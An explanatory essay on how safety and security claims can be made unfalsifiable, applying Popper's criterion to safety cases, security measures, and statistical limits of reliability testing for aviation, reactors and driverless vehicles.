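# Unfalsifiable safety claims and how assurance arguments are protected from refutation

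## Safety claims and the idea of falsifiability

A safety claim is a statement that a system, such as a reactor, an aircraft or a piece of software, will not cause more harm than people are prepared to accept. The claim is unfalsifiable if no observation could count against it. Some safety claims are unfalsifiable from the start because their wording is so loose that any event fits it. Others become unfalsifiable later, as their defenders respond to each failure with a new assumption. The term comes from the philosopher Karl Popper, who in the 1930s used falsifiability to distinguish empirical science from other kinds of thought. Safety engineers later adopted it.

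### What a safety case contains

In many industries a company must present a safety case for its system, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) traces the practice to a run of disasters, notably the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough factory explosion of 1974 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988. *Safety Cases* (Habli, Alexander and Hawkins) reports that new defence, nuclear and rail systems in Britain now need a safety case before they can enter service. It also found very little empirical work on whether safety cases improve safety.

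*The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2015) divides an assurance case into a claim, which states the property to be assured, evidence about the system's design and construction, and an argument that the evidence is enough to establish the claim. Suppose an automated shuttle carries passengers along a fixed route through a town, and the company that runs it begins its safety case with the sentence "the shuttle is designed to avoid credible pedestrian hazards". This is the top-level claim, which the rest of the safety case is meant to support. The narrower claims under it are that the sensors detect a person in the lane, that the brakes stop the vehicle in the distance available, and that the staff keep both in working order. The evidence consists of track-test results, brake measurements and maintenance records. The argument connects this evidence to the claims, for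 instance by reasoning that the engineers' list of hazards is complete and that every hazard on it has a remedy.

Engineers often draw this structure as a diagram. In Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), developed by researchers at the University of York, the diagram runs from claims ("goals") down through argument strategies to evidence ("solutions"), with side boxes for context. In Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE), developed by the consultancy Adelard, arrows run up from the evidence through each argument to the claim it supports, and the text justifying a step can be long. In both notations, the arguments are mostly inductive rather than proofs, so a claim can be false even if all the evidence for it is true.

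### What could show the shuttle claim false

Suppose the shuttle hits a man who has stepped out from behind a parked van. This would not contradict the safety case's top-level claim as it stands, though most people would take it as bad news for the safety case. The company can agree that the shuttle hit him but reply that it was *designed* to avoid such collisions. It can also reply that a person emerging from behind a van at that distance was not a *credible* hazard. To show a contradiction, a critic would need two premises that the safety case does not contain, one specifying which hazards are credible and one linking the design to what the shuttle does on the road.

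Some discoveries would still count against the sentence. If the design records contained no provision for pedestrians at all, "designed to avoid" would be hard to defend. But that evidence would come from the company's files, and nothing that happens in the street, where pedestrians are at risk, would be enough to refute the sentence.

The wording is close to real practice. Hawkins works through an insulin pump's safety case, in which the top-level claim is that the pump is "adequately safe for routine use" and the supporting argument deals with "identified credible hazards". But Hawkins defines each of these terms; the credible hazards, for example, are the ones in the pump's hazard log. The shuttle company has given no definitions. *Safe Design*, an essay on engineers' responsibilities, asks of any safety claim: "safe against what?" The company has not answered that question either. Engineers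 always aim to prevent unintended deaths and injuries when a product is used as intended, but whether they must also guard against foreseeable misuse or malice is a separate question. A reader of the shuttle claim cannot tell whether it covers a child running after a ball, or a teenager who steps into the lane for the fun of making the vehicle brake.

### Popper's criterion

In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, a translation of a book first published in Vienna in 1934, Popper (1959) tried to distinguish empirical science from everything else. Philosophers around him, such as Moritz Schlick and Friedrich Waismann, held that a statement has meaning only if someone could verify it. Popper objected that this would exclude the laws of physics. No number of black ravens verifies "all ravens are black", because the law covers ravens that nobody has seen, but one white raven contradicts it. He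 therefore proposed to call a statement empirical if it rules out some possible observation. By this criterion, "It will rain here tomorrow" is empirical because a dry day would refute it, while "It will rain or not rain here tomorrow" is not, because it is true whatever the weather.

The more exact version uses what Popper calls basic statements, which are reports of a particular fact at a particular place and time that other people can check. A claim's *potential falsifiers* are all the possible basic statements, true or false, that contradict it. The claim is falsifiable if it has at least one. Someone who makes the claim is committed to the falsity of every potential falsifier, but not to the truth or falsity of any other basic statement.

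A blunter claim than the shuttle company's would be "the shuttle never strikes a pedestrian". The report of the 8:40 collision is a potential falsifier of this claim, as is a similar report for any other time or stop. If the company weakens the claim to "the shuttle never strikes a pedestrian in daylight", reports of night-time collisions are no longer potential falsifiers. The weaker claim is safer to make but conveys less. Popper made the general point about laws of nature: "the more they prohibit the more they say".

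Popper's favourite contrast was between Einstein and Freud. General relativity implied a definite shift in the apparent position of stars near the sun, different from the one Newton's theory implied, and Arthur Eddington's observations of the 1919 eclipse could have contradicted it. Popper thought no observation could contradict psychoanalysis in this way. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* retells his example of two men, one of whom pushes a child into the water to drown it while the other dives in to save it. The psychoanalyst explains the first man's act by repression and the second's by sublimation. Whether or not Popper was fair to Freud, nothing that happens on the road could refute the claim that the shuttle was designed to avoid credible hazards, since the claim is compatible with the shuttle either stopping for the man or hitting him.

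None of this makes the shuttle claim false. A falsifiable claim may be true or false, and "the shuttle never strikes a pedestrian" is falsifiable even if the shuttle runs for twenty years without touching anyone. Falsifiability is also separate from evidential support. On the first day of service, that claim might be falsifiable with almost no evidence behind it, while the company's own sentence might rest on thousands of pages of test reports even though nothing that happens on the route could refute it.

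Unfalsifiable claims can still be meaningful. Popper complained that critics kept attributing the opposite view to him, and insisted that his criterion "draws a line inside meaningful language, not around it". A reader can learn something about the engineers' aims from the phrase "designed to avoid credible pedestrian hazards", but a town council would be wrong to read it as a forecast of how the shuttle will behave.

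### Logic, feasibility and acceptance

A claim is falsifiable in the logical sense if some possible observation would contradict it, and anyone can check this by comparing the claim's wording with possible observations. Even then, the claim may be hard to refute in practice, because the observation may not be feasible or whoever makes the claim may not accept the result.

Whether a claim can be tested in practice depends on instruments, money and time. Suppose the company claims that its shuttle always starts to brake within half a second of a person entering the lane. It is easy to describe what would refute this claim, so it is falsifiable in principle. But if the vehicle overwrites its sensor data every thirty seconds and saves a recording only after a crash, late braking that ends in a near miss leaves no trace, and in practice nobody outside the company will find a counterexample. Engineers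 know this problem well. In a mailing-list exchange that included Bishop (2014, *Safety Cases*), Martyn Thomas wanted developers to state what evidence would show that a system has the properties it needs, whether it is practical to get that evidence, and what they intend to do about the gap if it is not. He observed that the usual answer about the gap is to rely on having followed best practice as some standard describes it. Andrew Rae asked instead which tests would be adequate to reveal the problem if the system did *not* have the property. That question seems more useful, since a test that a shuttle that brakes late would pass as easily as one that brakes on time gives no reason to prefer the claim to its denial.

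Whether a claim's defenders will accept evidence against it depends on how they behave, which the claim's wording can't show. Popper conceded that a determined defender can always avoid refutation by adding an assumption, changing a definition or refusing to believe the observation, and he proposed rules of method against such rescues. Rejecting an observation is sometimes reasonable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that measurement error and biased observers can produce reports that only appear to contradict a theory, so scientists have to decide which reports to accept. Popper compared this decision to a jury's verdict, which jurors reach under agreed rules on the evidence before them, and which a later court may overturn. If the shuttle's log shows late braking and the engineers suspect a faulty clock, they are right to check the clock, but blaming the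 clock for every unfavourable log would protect the safety claim from refutation.

The comparison with a jury also shows a weakness in how safety claims are judged. Jurors are not supposed to have a stake in the verdict, but the owner of a safety case usually has a large one and is often the first to see and interpret the data.

### How well a criterion for science fits safety

The best reason for applying Popper's criterion to safety claims is that people rely on them before anyone knows the outcome. A passenger boarding a vehicle cannot know whether the trip will end in an accident, so she needs the safety case to give her some assurance about which things will not happen. A claim that no event on the road could falsify gives her no such assurance. Sandom (2011) similarly argues in *Safety Assurance* that engineers should treat a safety claim as a tentative hypothesis until people have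 tried hard to prove it false. Otherwise, a team that starts from the conclusion that its system is safe will gather supporting evidence and overlook the rest.

Bishop, who works at Adelard, adds that trying to falsify a claim and failing can increase confidence in it. He reports that the British nuclear regulator takes this approach when it requires checks, separate from the supplier's own, that could in principle refute the claim that a system is acceptable. Popper would have disagreed, because he held that surviving tests gives no grounds for thinking a theory true, or even probably true. A regulator can hardly work on that basis, since it uses the tests to decide whether to allow a system into use. Engineers who borrow Popper's criterion are adopting his demand that claims be open to refutation, without his scepticism about what passing a test shows.

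Safety cases also differ from the universal laws Popper had in mind, which don't refer to any individual planet or particle. A safety case supports a decision about one system, such as a particular shuttle with its own route and maintenance contract. A claim about one system can still be falsifiable, since Popper counted "it will rain here tomorrow" as empirical even though it concerns one place and one day. Nobody can ever finish checking a universal law, so it can be refuted but not verified. But if the company claims that its shuttle will strike no one in ten years of service, someone could in principle confirm this from the records after ten years, although by then the confirmation would be of little use to the passengers.

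Single events also carry a different weight in safety work than in Popper's account of science. He wrote that single occurrences which nobody can reproduce "are of no significance to science", and he would count a theory as falsified only after someone discovered a reproducible effect that contradicts it. Safety investigators cannot dismiss a death on those grounds. But Popper's requirement is less strict than it first appears. He recommended examining witnesses and documents if a reported family of white ravens had died before anyone could visit it, and safety investigators can do the same after a death.

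People may be hurt when a safety claim turns out to be wrong. Popper imagined scientists greeting a falsifying experiment as a success because it opens the way to a better theory, and Dias (2007), in *Engineering as cyclic problem solving*, gives failure a similarly vital role in engineering. But Staples (2015), who also applies Popper's philosophy to engineering, starts from the premise that engineers face different problem situations from scientists. In the shuttle example, the observation that refutes the claim may be an injured pedestrian. The useful potential falsifiers are those that can be observed earlier, such as a dummy knocked over on the test track or a braking distance two metres too long.

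Finally, "safe enough" contains a judgement that no observation can settle by itself. A year of records might refute the company's estimate of how often its shuttle hits people without settling how often is too often. The town could reasonably keep running a shuttle after its safety claim has failed, if the cars it replaced were more dangerous. It could also withdraw a shuttle whose claim has survived every test so far, because the tests were few and easy.

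## Which logical forms of safety claim can be refuted

A safety claim's logical form largely determines whether any event could refute it. One collision refutes "the shuttle never strikes a pedestrian", but the company could express the same confidence in a claim of another form that the collision would not refute.

### "No X happens during period T"

The claim "the shuttle strikes no pedestrian in its first year of service" has this form, and a report of one collision in that year refutes it. Popper pointed out that scientists can rewrite laws of nature as prohibitions of this kind. The conservation of energy, for instance, becomes "there is no perpetual motion machine", which a single working machine would refute.

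Engineers also make such claims about software. *Software Assurance Using Structured Assurance Case Models* gives the example of a claim that a program's code contains no specific exploitable weaknesses. One such weakness refutes the claim, but people can search for a long time without finding it. *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening* (Böhme, 2024) describes one in Suricata, a network intrusion detector. Years of fuzzing (feeding a program huge numbers of automatically generated inputs) had missed a one-line division by zero that could crash Suricata. A careful manual audit found it.

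### "X can be stopped"

"The attendant can stop the shuttle" is a claim about an ability, and no single failure contradicts it. Suppose the attendant presses the stop button and the shuttle rolls on for thirty metres. The company can reply that she pressed too late or not hard enough, and that the shuttle can still be stopped. A hundred failed presses would convince most people that the button is useless, but they would not logically rule out some way to stop the shuttle. "A hacker can take over the shuttle" has the same form, so a critic's warning can be as hard to refute as a company's assurance.

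These claims resemble what Popper called existential statements, such as "there are white ravens". One white raven would verify that statement, but nobody can search the whole world to show that there are none. Popper added that an existential statement can become testable as part of a richer theory. Attempts to find the element hafnium failed until Niels Bohr's theory predicted several of its properties, which gave chemists something definite to look for. The shuttle company could similarly claim that whenever the attendant presses the button at up to 20 km/h, the shuttle stops within five metres. This is a "never" claim because it rules out any longer stop under those conditions, so one run on the test track could refute it.

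### "Every hazard has an adequate measure"

To refute this claim, a critic must show that at least one hazard has no adequate measure against it. Suppose the hazard is a child running out between parked cars and the only measure is an automatic brake. In ten track tests, the shuttle stops in time eight times and hits a child-sized dummy twice. If the company has defined "adequate" as stopping in time in every test, the two failures refute its claim. If it has given no definition, it can decide after seeing the results that eight out of ten is adequate.

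The word "every" can cause the same problem. If the company means every hazard in its own hazard log, a hazard that nobody thought of is not a counterexample, even if it injures many people.

### "If used as intended, X does not happen"

Only a case in which the condition holds and the harm still occurs can refute a conditional claim. Adding a condition is a reasonable way to limit a claim if people can check the condition independently of the harm. "If the road is dry and the shuttle is travelling below 15 km/h, it does not strike anyone" rules out fewer events than the unconditional version, but anyone with the speed log and the weather records can tell whether a collision refutes it.

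A claim that a vehicle is safe "if used as intended" can be refuted only if the company has written down what it intends. Suppose the vehicle hits a man who stepped out from behind a parked van. If the company can decide after the collision whether he was using the road as intended, it can classify any collision as misuse, and no collision will refute the claim. In *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit*, Herley and van Oorschot compare vague claims to "no true Scotsman puts sugar in his porridge", which nobody can refute because the speaker has left open who counts as a true Scotsman. They recommend stating what evidence would falsify a claim, since this forces people to clear up vague terms and hidden assumptions.

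Warnings can have elastic conditions too. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, discusses warnings that a system will fail "given a sufficiently motivated attacker". If no attack succeeds, whoever gave the warning can always say that the attackers weren't motivated enough.

### Why nobody can refute "this measure is necessary"

Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, draws a broader conclusion about security measures from the logic of warnings that have no date. A prediction that harm will occur, with no time limit, can be verified but not falsified. For example, a warning that a thief will guess a six-character bank password is proved right as soon as a thief does so, but no number of years without such a theft proves it wrong, because the theft could still happen.

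Now let S be the set of all systems that will never suffer a bad outcome. When a system suffers one, we learn that it is not in S. But we can never observe that a system *is* in S, because that would require seeing its whole future. Let M be the set of systems that have some protective measure, such as a password of at least eight characters. Two claims about the measure are easy to confuse:

- "The measure is sufficient" means that every system in M is also in S (M ⊆ S). One system that has the measure and suffers a bad outcome refutes this.
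- "The measure is necessary" means that every system in S is also in M (S ⊆ M). Refuting this would take a system that is in S but lacks the measure. Since nobody can observe that a system is in S, no observation can refute it.

People can move from claiming that a security measure is sufficient to claiming that it is necessary without noticing, because the same evidence seems to support both claims. If accounts with random forty-character passwords go for years without a break-in, this fits both the claim that such passwords are sufficient and the claim that they are necessary. Herley mentions that he used a six-character lowercase password at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident. This does not refute the claim that longer passwords are necessary, because someone may guess his password next year.

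Herley argues that even a mathematical proof that a security measure is necessary needs a premise about what attackers can do, for instance that they can obtain the file in which a website stores its scrambled passwords. A successful attack will reveal a wrong assumption that attackers cannot do something, but nothing will ever reveal a wrong assumption that they can.

Security measures therefore tend to accumulate. A new kind of attack can show that the existing measures are insufficient, which is a reason to add another. But no observation can show that an existing measure is unnecessary, so there is no comparable reason to remove one. Rules that are each sensible can also become impossible to follow together. Herley cites a calculation that someone with a different 40-bit password for each of a hundred accounts would have to remember 4,525 random bits, which is like memorising the first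 1,362 places of π. People also can't easily decide which rules to drop. In a survey he cites, 231 computer security experts differed greatly over which advice to ordinary users was important.

In *Uncertainty in security*, his inaugural lecture at the University of Amsterdam, Dekker (2025) applies the argument to organisations. When someone proposes removing a security control, nobody can falsify the objection that the organisation would be less secure without it. Controls are therefore easy to add but hard to remove, and Dekker worries that the buildup of overlapping controls is itself becoming a risk.

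### What changes with a deadline or a comparison

Herley's proof applies only to claims with no time limit, as he acknowledges. Suppose we redefine S as the set of systems that get through 2027 without a break-in. At the end of the year we can observe which systems are in S, and any system in S that did not use the measure refutes the claim that the measure was necessary. A claim about next year still refers to part of the future, so it avoids Herley's objection that a definition of security that makes no reference to the future would defeat the purpose. *Security Science (SecSci), Basic Concepts and Mathematical Foundations* (2025) goes further and holds that every security claim has a limited lifetime, because it is about a particular system and a particular model of the attacks on it, and both may later need refining.

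A deadline makes the claim of necessity falsifiable, but too easy to refute. Many unlocked houses go a year without a burglary, but that is not a reason to stop locking doors. We usually want to know whether the measure makes harm less likely, which requires comparing systems with and without it.

Herley considers this kind of claim too, for instance that changing passwords regularly improves security. If people who change their passwords suffer fewer break-ins than people who don't, the evidence supports the claim. But if both groups do equally well, its defenders have three possible replies:

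- The measure may be a backup. Passengers on a ship with lifeboats fare no better than passengers on a ship without them, unless the ship sinks.
- Attackers may currently prefer an easier route, and may turn to this one later.
- The harm may be too rare for the comparison to detect. If an attack hits one user in a million each year, researchers would probably have to follow millions of users for several years to see a difference.

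Herley concludes that claims that a measure improves outcomes are unfalsifiable unless their defenders say under what conditions it should make a visible difference. This seems slightly too strong, since he also accepts that *worse* results among people who use the measure would refute the claim. He does show that a finding of no difference need not refute it, which is still serious because people can then keep a useless measure indefinitely.

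His remedy of stating the conditions works well for the shuttle. Suppose the company adds a backup brake circuit. In normal service, shuttles with and without it may have identical records for years. But the company can claim that when the first circuit fails, shuttles with the backup stop sooner, and it can test this on the track by disabling the first circuit. If the stopping distances are the same, the claim is false. Accidental hazards are also easier to study than attackers in one respect, because a hazard such as a parked van doesn't adapt to better brakes. The rarity of serious accidents remains a problem, as it does for any claim about very small probabilities.

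Herley also rejects replacing "secure" with a list of design goals. Engineers can check whether a system meets the goals, but nothing could show that meeting them is necessary for avoiding harm. He rejects defining a secure system as one to which nothing bad *can* happen, too, because nobody can observe that something is impossible.

In practice, people do sometimes drop security measures or admit that they were mistaken, so measures don't only accumulate. In the IEEE interview *Cormac Herley Rethinks How We Measure Cybercrime's Impact and Cybersecurity's Effectiveness* (2017), Herley says that security experts got a lot wrong about passwords and took decades to realize it. Even when a measure's defenders insist that it is necessary, others can argue that it costs too much or does harm. Dekker describes how a faulty update to CrowdStrike's protective software crashed about 8.5 million computers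 in 2024, while China, Russia and Iran, which avoid American software for political reasons, were not directly affected. The crash is clearly evidence of the harm the software can do, though it doesn't show that anyone would be secure without it.

### Learning from counterexamples

Böhme accepts that nobody can guarantee the security of a large software system and asks how engineers can make progress anyway. He proposes that security claims should develop through counterexamples, as Popper thought scientific theories do and the philosopher Imre Lakatos thought mathematical theorems do. Engineers apply a method of protecting a program, then look for a flaw it missed. When they find one, they repair the program, work out why the method failed, and change the method to deal with the most general version of the flaw. They then look for another flaw.

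Böhme's example is seL4, the small core of an operating system. Its 8,700 lines of code came with 200,000 lines of mathematical proof, and researchers proved that it would keep confidential information confidential. Four years later, the Spectre attack showed that an attacker could infer secrets from tiny differences in the processor's running time, which the proof had not covered. Böhme concludes that seL4 must also have a running time that does not depend on secrets.

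This procedure suits claims that a set of protections is sufficient, since a successful attack refutes them. It does less to stop measures from accumulating, because a successful attack usually gives engineers another one to add. The procedure also depends on people looking hard for flaws. Böhme warns that a system may appear secure only because nobody has had a reason to attack it, and recommends paying outsiders who find flaws.

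Spring, Moore and Pym argue in *Practicing a Science of Security* that many complaints about security being unscientific presume the views of the Logical Empiricists, which later scholars have largely modified or rejected. This is a fair warning against using falsifiability to decide what counts as science. But Herley explicitly takes no side on that question, and his argument about necessary measures requires only that nobody can observe the whole future.

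### Degrees of falsifiability

The seL4 researchers' claim of confidentiality rules out more when it is extended to timing. Popper compared falsifiable claims by what they rule out. He called one claim more falsifiable than another if it has all of the other's potential falsifiers and some more. He could not simply count potential falsifiers, because every falsifiable theory has infinitely many.

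A claim can gain potential falsifiers by becoming more general or more precise. In Popper's form, "whatever is F is also G", a claim becomes more general if F covers more cases, and more precise if G allows fewer outcomes. For example, "All planets move in ellipses" becomes more general if we replace "planets" with "heavenly bodies", and more precise if we replace "ellipses" with "circles", since a circle is a special kind of ellipse.

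Compare two versions of a claim about the shuttle:

- A: "In daylight, the shuttle stops before touching any adult in its lane."
- B: "By day or night, the shuttle stops at least one metre short of any person in its lane."

Version B is more general, because it includes children and night-time, and more precise, because it requires a gap of one metre. Every event that would refute A would also refute B, but a shuttle stopping half a metre short of a child at midnight would refute only B. B is therefore more falsifiable.

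Some versions can't be ranked this way. Suppose the company offers to promise either a one-metre gap from adults in daylight or no contact with anyone, day or night. A stop half a metre short of an adult at noon would refute only the first promise, and a collision with a child at midnight would refute only the second. Neither promise is more falsifiable in Popper's sense, so the town has to decide which matters more.

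Extra precision also helps only if instruments can detect the difference. Popper noted that no experiment can decide between two theories whose predictions differ by less than the available instruments can measure. If the shuttle's log records distances only to the nearest two metres, the town cannot tell from it whether the shuttle stopped half a metre or a full metre short of someone.

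## When claims of very small probability can be tested

Companies tend to claim that an accident is very unlikely, and seldom that it will never happen. They might claim, for example, that the shuttle has at most a one in a million chance of striking someone on any trip. A collision on the first trip would not contradict this claim, and neither would collisions on all of the first three, because the claim allows a tiny probability of three in a row.

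### Popper's difficulty and his answer

Popper saw that probability claims were a serious problem for his falsifiability criterion. Suppose someone claims that a coin lands heads half the time, and it then lands heads on every toss for an hour. In practice, anyone would abandon the claim. But a fair coin tossed for long enough should produce such a run, so neither the run nor any other finite series of tosses contradicts the claim. Popper concluded that probability statements are strictly unfalsifiable, although physicists routinely reject them.

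He also showed that if people can appeal to chance without limit, they can explain even gravity as a coincidence. They could say that particles move at random and that, if the universe lasts long enough, all of them will for a time happen to move as the law of gravity requires. A shuttle company could likewise blame any number of collisions on bad luck.

As a rule of method, Popper proposed that scientists treat sufficiently improbable results as if the hypothesis had ruled them out, and never explain a reproducible effect as an accumulation of chance events. The rule doesn't forbid a single improbable event, because he gave no weight to occurrences that nobody can reproduce. But safety investigators can sometimes make an accident reproducible. If they suspect that low sun blinded the shuttle's camera, they can drive the shuttle towards a low sun on the test track and see whether it fails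 to detect a dummy.

A *rejection rule* puts Popper's decision into numbers by fixing in advance which data will count as refuting a claim about probability. The town and the company could agree to reject the one-in-a-million claim if the shuttle strikes anyone in its first 10,000 trips. If the claim is true, the chance of a strike in those trips is at most about 1%, and this is the risk they accept of rejecting a true claim.

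A claim's critic and defender have to agree on what counts as too improbable before they see the data. Any exact sequence of twenty coin tosses has a probability of about one in a million, so someone who can choose the threshold afterwards can reject or save any claim. Popper thought it hardly mattered where physicists set the threshold, because they deal with such vast numbers of molecules that even a tenfold change makes no measurable difference. The choice matters a great deal to safety engineers, who may have only one or two accidents to go on.

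### One failure in a billion hours

Civil aviation guidance requires catastrophic failures to be "extremely improbable", meaning a probability of about one in a billion (10⁻⁹) or less per hour of flight. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) cite a US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) advisory circular for this figure and note that it excludes software faults. They report that even a system that just meets this requirement would have about a one in ten chance of failing catastrophically at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over thirty years, and each aircraft has many such systems.

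If a system fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, the probability that it runs for *n* hours without failing is e^(−λn), which falls to 5% when λn is about 3. A system with a failure rate above 3/*n* would therefore have less than a 5% chance of running that long without failing. When a system has run for *n* hours without failing, statisticians call 3/*n* the 95% upper bound on its failure rate. To bring this bound down to 10⁻⁹ per hour by testing alone, engineers would need 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years for a single unit.

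Evidence against the claim could come much sooner. If the true rate is one failure per billion hours, the probability of a failure in the first 100,000 hours, or about eleven years of continuous running, is about 1 in 10,000. One such failure would therefore refute the claim under almost any sensible rejection rule, even though the claim is nearly impossible to confirm by testing.

An early failure is likely, however, only if the claim is badly wrong. A rule with a 1% risk of rejecting a true claim would reject this one if a failure occurred in the first 10 million hours, which 1,000 aircraft flying ten hours a day would complete in under three years. The rule would almost certainly reject the claim if the true failure rate were a thousand times the claimed rate, but would have only about a 10% chance of rejecting it if the true rate were ten times the claimed rate. Three years without a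 failure would therefore be only weak evidence that the claim is true.

### The limits of testing

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar result by asking what someone with no prior opinion should conclude from a failure-free test. If a program has run for *t* hours without failing, that person should give it only an even chance of running another *t* hours without failure. To give it an even chance of surviving a billion hours, they would first have to see it run for a billion hours without failing. Anyone who wants to be confident sooner needs strong beliefs from sources other than the test, and Littlewood and Strigini examined what those sources might be.

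Fixing faults as they appear improves reliability less and less. In one command and control system, the engineers had to test nearly twelve times as long to raise the average time between failures less than fourfold. The faults that cause frequent failures show up early, leaving those that rarely cause them. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. A good record with earlier products also helps less than one might expect. If a development method has succeeded ten times out of ten, and nothing else is known about it, one formula gives a probability of 11/12 that it will succeed next time, far below the confidence that aviation requires.

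In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, published the same year, Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Even a test that ended at the first failure would take more than a million years on average with one unit, and 114 years with 10,000 units. They also extrapolated from an experiment in which researchers had removed bugs from six programs one at a time. Under the most convenient assumption about how reliability improves, finding the last bug that had to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

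Butler and Finelli found an exception. If a system receives one input a day in normal use and engineers can test it at ten inputs a second, testing would take only about sixteen months. But a flight control system receives ten or more inputs a second in normal use, so engineers can't speed up its testing this way.

Engineers often try to avoid the problem with redundancy. They have separate teams write three versions of a program, let the majority decide each output, and multiply the failure probabilities. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli (1991) give an example in which each version fails on one run in a million and the programs run once a second. If the versions fail independently, the whole system fails about once in 100 million hours. If they don't, the probability of failure in an hour could be anything from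 zero to about one in a hundred. To test whether two versions almost never fail together, engineers would have to measure a joint failure rate as small as the one they claim for the whole system, which is the kind of measurement they were trying to avoid. The multiplication may give the right answer, but testing can't establish that the failures are independent. Littlewood and Strigini cite experiments in which separately written programs failed together more often than independence would predict, partly because some inputs are hard for everyone.

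The aviation authorities had already conceded much of this. Their software guidance set no numerical requirement for software errors, on the grounds that no available method gave trustworthy figures, and relied on good development practice instead. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) looked back on their earlier message and thought it still held, but denied having set a fixed numerical limit on what engineers can show. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, but engineers then had to trust the simulation and the software that judged whether each output was correct.

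### Too little operation

The same issue came up in December 2025 on the System Safety mailing list. Ladkin (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, asked for comments on a 2016 paper by Kalra and a colleague at the RAND Corporation about how many miles driverless cars would have to cover to demonstrate their safety. One of the paper's estimates was 8.8 billion miles, which would take 100 cars about 400 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Jones (2025) called this "just silly", because 100,000 cars driving for an hour on 250 days a year would cover the distance in 14 years, and Tesla alone sells more than a million cars a year.

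Jones's arithmetic is correct, but Strigini (2025), who co-wrote the 1993 paper, replied that Kalra was asking a different question, which was whether test driving could justify putting a new vehicle on the road in large numbers. Jones's 100,000 cars are already on the road. Strigini compared this with aviation. The FAA knows from accident records that most types of large airliner have turned out to be safe, but when it certifies a new type, it has to judge whether that type will kill many passengers before anyone fixes its defects.

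Chambers (2025) objected to any reliance on operating experience, arguing that changing a line of code or one parameter of a neural network invalidates the hours that came before. His example was a single faulty firewall rule at the internet company Cloudflare, which took down much of the web in July 2019. A small change can have large effects, but if every change invalidated all earlier experience, decades of flying would give us no reason to trust an airliner after a routine software update. That conclusion seems too strong. Strigini agreed that the assumption of an unchanging system is normally wrong, but still found the calculation useful. If a claim has too little support even when every past mile counts, it will have less when some of those miles no longer apply.

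### Why airliners may differ from reactors

*The Aviation Paradox* (Downer, 2017) centers on how much past experience carries over to a new design. Downer argues that the official way of assessing airliners should not work, because regulators test components and combine the results in models but can never be sure that the tests resemble real conditions closely enough. For instance, they fire dead birds into a running engine, but experts disagree about what type, number and speed of birds to use. Birds also fly in flocks, so if one engine takes in a bird, the others are more likely to do so too. Yet airliners are about as reliable as the regulators predict.

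Downer argues that regulators actually rely on the record of earlier aircraft. Manufacturers change their designs very slowly, and they adopted electronic flight controls and composite materials only after air forces had used them for decades. Because a new airliner closely resembles its predecessors, their enormous service record is some evidence of how reliable it will be. The industry also studies its accidents and corrects the designs. After two de Havilland Comets crashed in 1953 and 1954, investigators found that stress at the corners of the rectangular windows had cracked the fuselage. Pressure tests had failed to reveal this problem, and manufacturers switched to oval windows.

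Downer argues that reactors are too few and too varied to build up the operating record needed to test claims of very small failure probability. They must be about as reliable per hour as airliners, but nobody can check their predicted reliability against experience, even long after a reactor has started up. He thinks Concorde shows that the aviation industry has no general method for predicting reliability. Concorde differed radically from earlier airliners, so their record was little help in predicting its reliability. It had only one serious accident in 27 years, but Downer considers this record highly misleading, and the small fleet flew too few hours to show much.

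The comparison is persuasive but has some weaknesses. By Littlewood and Strigini's figures, 1,000 aircraft of one type fly about 100 million hours in thirty years. If there were no catastrophic failures in that time, the record would support a rate of at most 3 such failures per 100 million hours, which is thirty times weaker than the official requirement. Supporting the requirement itself would take 3 billion hours, so statisticians would have to pool about thirty such fleets and assume that the different types are alike in the relevant ways.

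Judging how similar two designs are is also hard. Downer cites Slayton and Spinardi's finding that many aviation engineers regard the move to composites as a radical innovation, and replies that this shows how conservative the engineers are. But if they had called the change minor, he would presumably have taken that as a sign of stability too, so his argument needs an independent measure of novelty. Littlewood and Strigini point out that no such measure exists for software, and that even small improvements can backfire. Strengthening one part of a structure can shift the strain to another part that nobody designed to bear it.

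Reactor pumps, valves and generators have long service records, as a defender of nuclear power could point out. But to get from those records to the probability of a meltdown, engineers must assume that backups fail independently, and Downer notes that the safety assessments for Fukushima went wrong on this point. His contrast between airliners and reactors therefore seems right, as long as we don't take it to mean that anyone knows the reliability of a new airliner on its first day in service.

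### Which claims a fleet can test in time

The 3/*n* bound roughly shows which claims testing can support while the answer is still useful. The table applies it to four claims, with invented but plausible amounts of testing, assuming no failures occur and nothing important changes.

| Claim | Amount of testing | Time to support the claim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Emergency shutdown software fails at most once in 10,000 demands | 1,000 simulated demands a day | 30 days |
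| The shuttle strikes at most one person per million kilometres | 30 shuttles, each driving 100 km a day | just under 3 years |
| An airliner system fails catastrophically at most once in a billion hours | 1,000 aircraft, each flying 10 hours a day | about 820 years |
| A reactor melts down at most once in a billion hours | 400 identical reactors, running continuously | about 860 years |

Tests can support the claim about shutdown software before anyone depends on the software, if the simulated demands are realistic. Data from operating the shuttle fleet can support the claim about the shuttles in time to inform a decision about expanding the service, but the first passengers and pedestrians bear the risk while the data is collected.

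A single fleet could support the last two claims only in principle. The airliner fleet could still expose a badly false claim within a few years, but only through a crash, unless engineers also watch for earlier warning signs. Four hundred identical reactors would be just as informative, but real reactors differ so much that a failure or a failure-free decade at one is weaker evidence about the others.

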